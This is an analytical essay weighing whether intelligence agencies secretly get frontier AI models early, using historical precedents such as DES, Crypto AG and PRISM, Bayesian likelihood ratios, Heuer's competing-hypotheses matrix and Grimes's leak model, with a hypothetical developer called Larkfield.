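The appeals court's reasoning bears on claim 5. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The government would have little reason to fear this if the agencies had the weights of a secret, stronger Claude and could run it without the company. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer could hide a flaw in a model before handing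 it over, and the government had an interest in making the risk sound serious.

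## Earlier cases of secret government access to private technology

People have suspected secret dealings between intelligence agencies and technology companies for decades, and in several cases the truth eventually came out. Those cases give a rough idea of how often agencies get a company's product before the public and what kind of evidence settles the question. Some of the most famous are poor parallels for AI, because the agency's own staff had discovered something or the agency was reading other people's messages, rather than getting a product early from a company.

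### Computers built for codebreakers

The clearest cases of early supply date from the 1950s. In December 1950 the company Engineering Research Associates delivered a computer, ATLAS, to the US Navy's codebreakers, whose work later passed to the NSA. The company planned to sell the same design commercially but built only one, because a better machine was already on the way. Snyder, who had retired from the NSA, told this story in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (1977) and complained that public histories had left the codebreakers out.

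Getting a machine early did not always help the NSA. In March 1958 Philco delivered SOLO, the first fully transistorised computer in the United States, and only later sold a commercial version. NSA engineers spent about a year fixing SOLO's faults, and the agency never used it on large operational problems.

HARVEST, which IBM delivered in 1962, is the closest earlier parallel to claim 5. IBM never planned to sell it to anyone else, and a 1957 study estimated that it would do most jobs 100 to 200 times faster than the equipment of the day. HARVEST was more powerful than any machine the public could buy, but its existence wasn't secret, because IBM's designers described it in a book published in 1962.

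In 1955 IBM offered the NSA a related machine that it could have had sooner. Snyder says people considered the $3.5 million price a bargain, but the NSA declined because the memory and tape storage were not ready and the design did not suit its work. An agency offered an early snapshot of Larkfield's L4 might also prefer to wait for the finished model.

Codebreakers got these machines first largely because the government paid for the research. One NSA programme on faster circuits had a budget of $25 million over five years. Snyder wrote that by the 1970s the leading computer firms could mostly fund their own research. AI developers raise most of their money privately, so the NSA can't expect to get a model first by being its sponsor.

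### Windows and its flaws

The closest precedent for claim 2 is the NSA's testing of Windows Vista. In January 2007, three weeks before consumers could buy Vista, Microsoft acknowledged that the agency had helped secure it. Klein and Nakashima (2007) report in *For Windows Vista Security, Microsoft Called in Pros* that an NSA red team had attacked the system as a skilled intruder would, and a blue team had helped Defense Department administrators configure it.

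Microsoft had been getting such help for about four years, including on Windows XP. XP went on sale in 2001, so that review came after its release. Schaeffer (2009), in *Statement for the Record*, told a Senate subcommittee that the NSA had also worked on a security guide for Windows 7 that year, in step with the product's launch. NSA staff presumably needed a pre-launch version of Windows 7 to do that.

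The NSA tested Vista free of charge, so there may have been no contract for an outsider to find. Microsoft proposed making the agency's role public because disclosure was good for business, and one analyst compared the result to a seal of approval.

Vista is a weaker precedent for claim 3. For a spy agency, an operating system is mainly something to defend or break into. A model like L4 can itself break into systems, so an agency that has it for testing has more reason to use it in its own work.

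Microsoft has also given governments early warning of flaws in its software. In 2010 it announced a programme to share technical details of flaws with some government organisations before releasing the fixes (Nextgov, *Microsoft to give governments heads up on security vulnerabilities*, 2010). In 2013 Bloomberg reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that intelligence agencies were getting such information.

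Silicon UK's *Microsoft Gives Vulnerability Data To US Intelligence Before The Public* relayed the story and Microsoft's reply that its warnings about software flaws gave agencies "an early start" on protecting government systems. Two officials said Microsoft didn't learn how the agencies used the warnings. An agency could have used a flaw to break into foreign computers before their owners installed the fix, but the story did not establish that any agency had.

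Microsoft also gives private security firms early warnings about software flaws, and these can reach governments indirectly. In 2025 Microsoft cut back its warnings to firms in countries that require firms to report flaws to the state, including China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). A trusted partner with early access to an AI model could likewise pass what it learned to an intelligence agency without its own access.

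### Mathematics that stayed secret

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method designed at IBM. The NSA had evaluated it, and IBM would not publish all the reasons behind the design. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness that only it could exploit.

IBM was keeping secret a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes each message with the same secret key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two. Some patterns of difference turn up more often than others, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

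Academic researchers published the technique in 1990. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explained that he and the other designers had known of it by 1974 and built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept it secret because it worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if they had published it. IBM and the NSA were hiding something, as critics suspected, but it made DES stronger.

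The NSA's exact role is still unclear. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design. In 2011 an NSA official, Dickie George, said, "We had to change the S-boxes", meaning the tables at the core of the cipher. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), George had pieced the story together from old notes that did not all agree. Coppersmith does not say whether IBM or the NSA discovered the technique first.

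The DES case resembles the events of late 2026, when AI developers privately told the NSA about weaknesses in internet encryption. In both cases, a company and the agency shared mathematics that could help break encryption and kept it from the public for a time.

Public-key cryptography is a purer case of an agency getting ahead through its own research. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ proved that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Two colleagues had found practical methods by early 1974. American academics published the same idea in 1976 and a working system in 1977, and GCHQ did not officially disclose its earlier discovery until 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie*, a US government profile of one of those academics.

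No company had given GCHQ anything, so the case doesn't help estimate how often companies give agencies secret access to their technology. It also shows that an agency can invent something first without seeing all its uses. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the GCHQ team did not think of digital signatures, one of the invention's main uses today.

### Crypto AG and PRISM

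Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly became its joint owners. The company exported some machines with encryption weak enough for its owners to break.

Swiss police looked into the rumours in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without finding out who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned it, and kept this from the country's political leaders. An official inquiry may therefore find nothing even when another part of the same government knows the answer.

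In February 2020 German, American and Swiss news organisations, which had obtained an internal American history of the operation, revealed the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG (DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020)). A Swiss parliamentary committee later examined the history and found it authentic, although some details about Switzerland were wrong (GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020)). The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the story "not new news" because people had suspected the company's machines for years (Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*).

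PRISM is the programme people mention most often when they argue that technology companies secretly work with the NSA. The public learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents. Under PRISM, the government sends a company an identifier, such as a foreign target's email address, and the company hands over messages to or from it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) explains that the law compels companies to do this.

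In both cases, the agencies got the messages of a company's customers, either by owning the company or by legal order. Neither case involved early access to a product. PRISM does show that several large companies can keep an arrangement with the NSA secret for years, though they had no choice about taking part.

### How the secrets came out

The table counts the years from the start of each arrangement or discovery to the first solid account of it.

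| Case | What outsiders suspected | What was true | Years hidden | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early computers | Little, as histories omitted the agencies | Codebreakers got some machines before commercial buyers | Up to 27 | A participant's account |
| DES | A planted weakness | A hidden strength | 18 | Outside rediscovery, then a participant's account |
| Public-key cryptography | That an agency had found it first | GCHQ had | 27 | Declassification |
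| Crypto AG | Rigged machines | The CIA and its German partner owned the firm | 50 | Leak, then a parliamentary inquiry |
| Windows testing | An NSA back door | The NSA tested Vista before its consumer release | About 4 | The company's acknowledgement |
| Microsoft's flaw warnings | That agencies exploited the flaws | Agencies reportedly got early details, and their use is unknown | 0 to 3 | The company's announcement, then unnamed sources |
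| PRISM | Secret mass surveillance | Companies handed over targets' messages under legal orders | 5 to 6 | Leak, then declassification |

The decisive evidence in these cases came from people who had done the work, documents written inside an agency, or a company that chose to speak. None of the secrets first came out through a court case or contract database. After both leaks, an official body with access to classified material confirmed the main facts, which convinced most people who had doubted the press.

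The Senate's inquiry into DES answered the charge of NSA tampering much sooner than waiting for a leak would have. Committee staff began in late 1977, interviewed people at the NSA and IBM, and published their main findings the following April, though they could not tell the public about differential cryptanalysis. A committee could investigate intelligence agencies' early access to AI models in the same way.

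The suspicions were often partly right. Critics of DES correctly suspected a secret but were wrong about what it was, and most people who distrusted Crypto AG's machines did not know who owned the firm. Someone who suspects today that the NSA has a special arrangement with an AI developer could likewise be right that one exists but wrong about what it provides. The arrangement might involve testing, for instance, but no secret model.

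### Technologies that reached the agencies late

In a more recent case, the CIA got its own version of a commercial service years after businesses could use the public one. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006. The CIA signed a contract for an isolated version in 2013, and it opened in 2014, about eight years after the public service.

The first years of large language models were similar. In May 2024, Microsoft finished an 18-month effort to put GPT-4 in its top secret cloud, 14 months after the public got the model.

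In the early 1970s the NSA had a near-monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise in the United States. By 2009, Schaeffer was telling senators that national security systems depended heavily on commercial products. The delays before agencies got cloud computing and GPT-4 are a better guide to AI access than ATLAS is, because agencies still have to build separate data centres and approve what runs in them. But these delays are evidence only about ordinary supply, and don't show whether agencies get models earlier through special arrangements.

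### How far the comparison holds

Ellis needed little more than paper to make his discovery, and the IBM team behind DES had about ten members and a few consultants. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and many specialists, nearly all of whom work for private companies. An intelligence agency is therefore very unlikely to have trained a better one in secret. If claim 5 is true, a developer has almost certainly supplied the model or the version.

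Supplying the agency with L4 would be much easier than supplying a computer was. IBM delivered HARVEST almost four years after signing the final contract. Larkfield could copy L4's weights in hours without making another customer wait. The agency would still need suitable chips to run the copy.

Secrecy may be harder to keep at a company with thousands of employees, many of whom talk to reporters and to friends at rival firms. They would notice a secret training run, because it uses a lot of computing power for weeks. But giving the NSA early access to a model the company already planned to release might involve only a dozen people. The size of the workforce is therefore better evidence against a secret model than against early access to one planned for release.

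### The cases nobody knows about

These seven cases can't show what share of new technologies the agencies got early. Few people write about a product that the NSA got on the same day as everyone else, so the list makes early access look more common than it was. The list also leaves out cases that are still secret, which has the opposite effect.

Agencies and companies influence which cases become public. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that his profession normally reveals its secrets only when secrecy has no further benefit. GPDel found that the Swiss intelligence service, against its own rules, destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014. In 2007 an NSA official said that Microsoft was the only company with "this kind of relationship" that had been publicly acknowledged, and he would not discuss the agency's security work with other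 software firms.

The table also leaves out secrets that haven't come out yet, which makes recent secrets look shorter than they are. An arrangement that began in 2003 can appear only if it came out within 23 years, while one that began in 1970 could have stayed hidden for 50 years and still be included. The short times for Windows and PRISM may mean that secrets now come out faster, or that longer ones from the same period are still hidden.

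With those limits, these cases make claim 2 more believable, because the NSA has openly tested at least one major commercial product before its release. They support claim 3 less, since the documented cases of early operational use come from a time when the government paid for the machines. None of the seven cases shows an agency routinely getting every company's best product first, as claim 4 requires. Any base rate used in a calculation should therefore be a wide range, estimated separately for each claim.

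The lack of a leak so far is weak evidence against secret early access to AI models. If a developer began secretly supplying models to the NSA in 2023, and the secret lasted 18 years, as the one about DES did, the public would find out in 2041.

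## How to weigh evidence when much of it is secret

The public evidence on early access is mostly weak, and some of it conflicts. In June 2026 Trump described national security staff as behind the public, yet unnamed officials said the NSA already had Mythos. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a consistent way to combine evidence like this. It shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, though it can't replace the missing documents.

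### Bayes' rule

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 3 mean the claim is a third as likely to be true as false. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which in this case is 25%.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

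new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 25% chance that the NSA already has Larkfield's L4, and then learns that six Larkfield engineers have rented flats near the agency's headquarters. If the rentals had a 20% chance of happening with the NSA having L4 and a 4% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds that the NSA has L4 rise from 1/3 to 5/3, and the probability from 25% to about 63%.

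A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the odds that a claim is true, and a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't change them. Evidence can therefore fit a claim perfectly without supporting it. For example, an agency running secret models would need guarded, windowless rooms. The NSA has such rooms, but it would have them even if it ran no secret models.

### When silence counts against a claim

Silence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to see public evidence if the claim were true. If a true claim had a 90% chance of coming to light by now, and a false one would have produced nothing, the likelihood ratio of silence is 10% divided by 100%, or 0.1, which is strong evidence against the claim. If that chance were only 3%, the ratio would be 0.97, and silence would be almost no evidence against the claim.

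If the health department had been using GPT-5.6 a month before the public, some of its thousands of employees would probably have mentioned it. Nobody did, which is good evidence that the department didn't have it. Forty people in a secure NSA office would have kept quiet, so the lack of reports from them is very weak evidence that they didn't have the model.

Suppose 99 of every 100 officials whose agency had early access to a model would answer "no comment" when asked about it. Perhaps 90 of every 100 officials whose agency had no early access would give the same answer, to avoid setting a precedent. A "no comment" would then be only 1.1 times as likely (99/90) from an agency with early access as from one without, so it would barely change the odds that the agency had access.

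Tim Kosiba's refusal in August to say whether the NSA had an unreleased model is of this kind. His wish for "all the models" is slightly more informative, but its meaning depends on the exact words. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* describes him as wanting all the models "on the market", which would limit the wish to models that anyone can buy, but the quotation has no such limit.

### A calculation for claim 4

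The numbers below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. They apply to claim 4, that intelligence agencies routinely get models before anyone else outside the developer.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if claim 4 is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 3 (0.33) | 25% |
| An official text admits a gap (NSPM-11) | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 14% |
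| An official refuses to say (Kosiba) | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.18 | 15% |
| Unnamed sources report early use of one model (Mythos Preview) | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.37 | 27% |

The starting odds are a guess based on background facts. Agencies have a strong motive for early access, but none of the earlier cases involved an agency getting every company's best product first. NSPM-11 halves the odds because a president whose agencies always got models first would be less likely to complain that they were behind. The Mythos report doubles the odds because an agency that always got models first would have had Mythos, while one without routine access might have got it as an exception.

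The final 27% is close to the starting 25%, because the memorandum and the news report cancel out. Changing one assumption at a time gives a better idea of how much the answer can be trusted:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 9 | 11% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 1 | 52% |
| NSPM-11 counts for more (0.2) | 13% |
| NSPM-11 counts for less (0.8) | 37% |
| The refusal counts for nothing (1) | 25% |
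| The news report counts for more (5) | 48% |
| The news report counts for nothing (1) | 15% |

Two people who agreed about every piece of evidence could still reach 11% and 52% because they started with different estimates. They would do better to argue about how often agencies have got such technology first than about Kosiba's silence, which changes the estimate by two percentage points.

The example also leaves out some evidence, such as the fact that private companies had Mythos Preview by March. A full calculation would probably give a figure below 27%.

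### Reports that share a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when each piece of evidence adds something the others don't. News stories often fail this condition. Tech Times, the Free Press Journal and The Decoder all repeated Axios's April story about the NSA and Mythos Preview, so all four reports rest on the same two sources. Someone who treated them as four separate pieces of evidence and gave each a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 16 instead of 2, and would put the probability of claim 4 at 75% instead of 27%.

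Once Axios had published, other outlets would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1. Some repeats also added mistakes. *NSA Now Uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview After Long Feud With Pentagon* (Richard, 2026) described the roughly 40 organisations with access as 40 "administrations" under the US government and the Pentagon. That would have meant an enormous government head start, but most of the known organisations were companies.

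The retellings even differ on how many sources Axios had. Richard counts the person who described wider use in the Defense Department among the original two sources. Kanchwala (2026), in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Despite Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'*, calls that person a third source.

It is harder to weigh two newspaper stories that report different events but may draw on the same official. The second story should get a likelihood ratio between 1 and the ratio it would get if it were fully independent. The same caution applies to sceptical evidence. NSPM-11 and the White House fact sheet about it came from one office in one week, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

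### Competing hypotheses

The calculation above tests one claim against its opposite. Intelligence analysts have a method for comparing several explanations at once. Richards Heuer developed it in articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986 and later collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

Heuer thought most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest and then look for evidence that supports it. They usually find plenty, without noticing that most of it would support other answers too. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has eight steps to prevent this:

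1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each, including evidence that ought to exist but doesn't.
3. Put both in a matrix and judge each piece of evidence against every hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well.
5. Try to disprove each hypothesis, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it.
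6. Check how much the result depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the judgment.

The third step takes the most work. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. In his example, about whether Iraq would retaliate for a US bombing in 1993, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he planned. An official's "no comment" deserves no weight for the same reason.

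The matrix below applies the method to models that developers eventually release. Under "testing only", the NSA examines unreleased models but doesn't use them in its own work. Under "occasional use", it has used some of them for its missions through special arrangements. "Routine first access" is claim 4.

| Evidence | No early access | Testing only | Occasional use | Routine first access | Does it discriminate? |
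|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 describes agencies as behind the public | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Yes |
| Kosiba would not say whether the NSA had an unreleased model | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Unnamed sources described NSA use of Mythos Preview | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
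| Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Yes |
| A task force formed in spring 2026 to get commercial models onto top secret networks | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Yes |

DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that CISA had got the model about a week earlier. That was some nine weeks after the first Glasswing partners got it, and roughly when the public got Fable 5. The delay is good evidence that the government as a whole doesn't come first. It is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, because CISA is a civilian agency and the NSA could have been the first to get the model.

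The last row comes from The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico story with three unnamed sources. General Rudd, the head of the NSA, set up the task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks. If the NSA had been running every new model there before anyone else, it would already have known how. The conflict is mild because the agency could have used early models on a less secret network.

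Occasional use comes out as the most likely hypothesis because it is the only one with no evidence against it. The sixth step shows that this result is fragile, since both rows that conflict with "no early access" and "testing only" rest on unnamed sources. If the reporters who relied on those sources were misled, there would be no evidence against the first two hypotheses either. The matrix also can't separate those two from each other without a row about testing, such as the NSA's membership of CAISI's taskforce, which would count against "no early access".

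Heuer suggests that an analyst who wants more precision can replace each "fits" or "conflicts" in his table with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one cell in a row by another then gives a likelihood ratio, which can be used in Bayes' rule.

### What "unlikely" means to an analyst

American intelligence agencies have an official vocabulary for results like 27%. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts seven terms with fixed ranges:

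| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale claim 4, at 27%, is unlikely. Claim 3, which the news reports make very likely, would sit between 80% and 95%.

The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Analysts must not put both in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. For example, an analyst could write that intelligence agencies are unlikely to get every model first, then add in a second sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because the inputs are guesses and the best records are secret.

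A writer in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports that only a tiny percentage used the seven-term scale. The writer thinks four categories would work better, since nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The example on claim 4 supports this view, because changing only the starting odds moved the result from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance". Choosing among seven terms therefore suggests more precision than the evidence allows.

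### Shallow and deep secrets

How much weight to give silence also depends on whether anyone knows there is something to look for. In the law review article *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) distinguishes two kinds of government secret. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can estimate roughly what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even the secret's existence, so nobody outside the group can ask about it or object. Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it to private disputes.

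The encryption discoveries of 2026 were first a deep secret and then a shallow one. While the developers were telling only the government, the public didn't know there was anything to ask about. The secret became shallow on 2 December, when the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to important systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, but didn't describe the mathematics.

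Pozen sees depth as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper when fewer people know of it, when they are all the same sort of people, when outsiders know less about it, and when they find out later. If three NSA lawyers learn of a project that only hackers knew about, it becomes less deep, since lawyers are more likely to object. On these measures the five claims look like this:

| Claim | What outsiders know | Depth |
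|---|---|---|
| 1. Government testers get unreleased models | CAISI announced it, but most models and dates are missing | Barely a secret |
| 2. Intelligence agencies take part | The NSA belongs to the testing group, but its part in any test is unknown | Shallow |
| 3. Mission use of a model the public could not get | Unnamed sources have described one family of models | Shallow for Mythos since April 2026, possibly deep for others |
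| 4. Routine first access | Officials have a process for early access and won't say who uses it | Shallow |
| 5. Models stronger than any the public knows of | Nothing specific | Deep, if true |

Whether the secret in claim 5 is deep or shallow depends on how specifically one describes it, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. Many people suspect that intelligence agencies have some kind of secret AI, so the secret is shallow when described that generally. But no outsider would know to ask about a particular version of L4 in a particular building, so that would be a deep secret.

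The encryption story also made claim 5 a little shallower. 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the BBC's, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they made their discoveries while testing unpublished models. The public therefore knows that such models exist inside the companies and are very good at mathematics. If the NSA had a copy of one, it would be debatable whether the public had "been told of" it, since nobody has published its name or abilities.

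How deep a secret is affects how people search for it. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that a researcher can't make a freedom of information request for a record without suspecting that it exists. Protect Democracy could sue for the White House framework because an official had confirmed that it was finished, but nobody could have filed a useful request in August for the encryption discoveries.

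If people have looked hard for evidence of claim 4 and found none, that is some evidence against it. For claim 5, hardly anyone knows where to look, so the likelihood ratio of finding no evidence is close to 1. Heuer warns analysts not to confuse an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. His example is deception, which leaves little evidence when done well. Claim 5 is unproven in this sense, which is a reason to keep it on the list but doesn't make it probable. The case against it has to rest on other facts, such as the cost of training a model and the agencies' dependence on the companies.

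### How long a secret lasts

The rule about silence requires an estimate of how likely a secret was to leak. The best-known attempt at one is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test theories such as a faked moon landing. He assumed that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If the number of people stays constant, the probability that the secret has come out is

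L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

where t is the time in years, N is the number of people who know, p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, and e is about 2.718. The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM programme, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. The estimate was lowest for PRISM, at about 4 in a million per person per year, and highest for the FBI case, at about 245 in a million.

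Suppose 200 people at the NSA and several developers have known for three years that the agency gets every model first. At the higher rate, the chance of a leak in any one year is 1 − 0.999755^200, or about 0.048. Multiplying by three years gives 0.143, and 1 − e^(−0.143) is about 0.13. There would be a 13% chance that the public had found out. The results for other numbers of people vary enormously:

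| People who know | Chance of a leak in three years, lower rate | Chance of a leak, higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |

Subtracting each of these figures from one gives the likelihood ratio of silence. If 1,000 people knew and the higher rate were right, three years without a leak would have a likelihood ratio of 0.52, which would lower the probability of claim 4 from 27% to 16%. At the lower rate, the probability would hardly change. If a dozen people knew, silence would be almost no evidence at either rate.

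Critics have attacked nearly every part of the model. The philosopher Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that nobody can learn how often secrets get out by studying only the ones that did, because the others are still hidden. Hagen adds that the three scandals have little in common. Researchers on the Tuskegee study published their work in medical journals, while Edward Snowden ran great personal risks to expose PRISM. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that the people who exposed the scandals had not taken part in them.

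Grimes's headcounts are doubtful as well. For PRISM, he used the NSA's whole staff of 30,000, although he accepted that far fewer would have known. If only 300 people knew, each would be 100 times more likely to leak than he estimated. He chose large numbers to favour the conspirators. His headcounts therefore make leaks look too rare, while his choice of cases probably makes them look too likely, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

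Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought the mathematics was wrong. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error that affected groups whose size changes over time, but not the groups of constant size used above.

The formula has a further problem with very large groups. It caps the yearly chance of a leak at 1, so even a secret that everyone on Earth knew would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year. In 2016 Grimes calculated that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for 3.17 years before exposure became 95% likely. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gives a figure of only 45 weeks for about 887,000 such employees, mostly because Grimes had switched from years to weeks. The choice of unit makes little difference for a few hundred people, so the smaller examples above still hold.

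A more basic objection is that early access doesn't need to stay secret for long. Hagen, following David Coady, notes that many conspiracies need to stay hidden only long enough to succeed. In the Larkfield example, the NSA gets its whole advantage in the 60 days before L4 goes on sale. If 200 people know and the higher leak rate applies, the chance of exposure in that time is under 1%.

The events of 2026 give two rough and conflicting checks on the model. Axios reported the NSA's use of Mythos Preview only 12 days after Anthropic announced it. The encryption talks, which involved at least three developers and two government bodies, seem to have stayed out of the news for months. Secrets may leak much faster when they concern an AI model that dozens of organisations share, in the middle of a political fight, than when everyone involved wants to protect them.

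### Where the two common positions go wrong

Many people skip this weighing and hold one of two simple views. Some think intelligence agencies must have early access, since they have the motive and the means. Others think nobody should believe this without documents. Hagen quotes philosophers who defend something close to each view, though both were writing about government secrets in general, well before frontier models existed.

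Lee Basham is closest to the first. He argued in 2001 that openly secretive institutions are normal in modern states and appear "quite successful" at controlling extremely disturbing information. Their leaders are experienced at keeping secrets, so an outsider's failure to find one proves little. The argument is strong when applied to AI. The NSA exists to break into networks, and the best models are good at that. It can offer developers money, security clearances and help against foreign spies, and the government has shown that it can take their products off the market. The law lets the agency hide nearly everything it does. It would be odd if an agency with those advantages waited for the public release.

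Motive and means are good reasons to start with a higher probability, but it is a mistake to count them again as evidence of what happened. The CIA presumably wanted GPT-4 as much as it wants today's models, yet it didn't get a top secret version until long after the public release. Motive is also no help in distinguishing the five claims, because the NSA presumably wants every kind of access they describe but may not have all of them.

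If a leak would make claim 4 more probable, the absence of a leak must make it less probable, even if only slightly. People who hold this view sometimes make the mistake of treating the lack of evidence as a sign of how good the secrecy is. Someone who becomes more confident after every leak, but never less confident when there are none, will end up certain of almost anything.

For the second view, Hagen quotes Brian Keeley, who argued in 1999 that people aren't justified in believing a conspiracy theory if it has been around for a while and others have investigated it without finding damning evidence. Government agencies are "plagued with leaks and rumors", he wrote, so an explosive secret would not stay hidden for long. His argument is the best support for demanding documents, though he didn't demand them himself. Anyone can check a dated contract or an access log, while unnamed sources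 may be mistaken or pursuing a grudge. The story of the 40 "administrations" shows how quickly a claim can grow. A strict rule also keeps people from treating a dozen weak hints as proof.

The NSA and the developers hold the relevant documents, and the law lets them refuse to release them. The public would therefore have no document showing whether the NSA used Mythos Preview in March, whether or not it did. Someone who accepts only documents as evidence would reach the same conclusion in both cases and so learn nothing. They would also have to reject an official's account of the Mythos exercise on the government's own networks, which the official gave even though it was embarrassing.

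Rejecting a claim until a document appears also treats "unproven" as "false". That may suit a court deciding whether to punish someone, but people have to make other decisions with less proof. A foreign government that insisted on documents before doubting Crypto AG's encryption machines would have trusted them until 2020.

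## What evidence would settle each claim

Claim 1 is settled, but the other four rest on inference, unnamed sources or guesswork. Most of the records that could settle them probably already exist, because developers have to know who uses their models and agencies have to know what runs on their networks.

One dated record could prove claim 2, 3 or 5, because a single case is enough to make any of them true, but disproving them would take a complete set of records. Proving claim 4 would take first-access dates for perhaps a dozen models from several developers. Claim 4 is also the easiest to refute, because the agencies would not routinely be first if banks or software companies got four of those twelve models before any intelligence agency did.

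To settle claim 3, an investigator would need to see the requests sent to the model, or the agency's own record of the task. The date of the requests isn't enough. Suppose Larkfield's log shows that an NSA account sent 40,000 requests to L4 on 20 April, 19 days before L4 went on sale. That would show the agency had early access, but the requests could have been part of a scored test or an attack on a foreign ministry.

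### The decisive records

| Claim | Record | What would confirm the claim | What would refute it | Who holds the record | What stops its release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Staff lists from tests of unreleased models | An NSA specialist wrote or ran part of a test | Complete lists with no intelligence staff | CAISI, the NSA, developers | Confidentiality terms and the NSA's 1959 statute |
| 2 | Text of the White House framework | Nothing by itself, but a fixed role for NSA staff would help | Nothing by itself, but a ban on intelligence staff would count against it | ONCD, and perhaps companies that saw a draft | FOIA exemptions 1, 3 and 5 |
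| 3 | Access logs with dates and tasks | Work on a real target or network before public release | Complete logs showing only tests | The NSA, and developers for hosted models | Classification and customer confidentiality |
| 3 | Contract terms on unreleased models | Nothing by itself, but permission for operations would help | Nothing by itself, but a testing-only clause would count against it | Agency contracting offices, developers | Classification and trade secrets |
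| 3 | Sworn testimony | A firsthand account of the work | Denials from everyone who could have approved it | Officials and company engineers | Secrecy rules, which push such answers into closed hearings |
| 4 | List of everyone who had each model early, with dates | An intelligence agency came first for nearly every model | Others came first for several models | Developers, with some partner names at ONCD | Classification and confidential customer lists |
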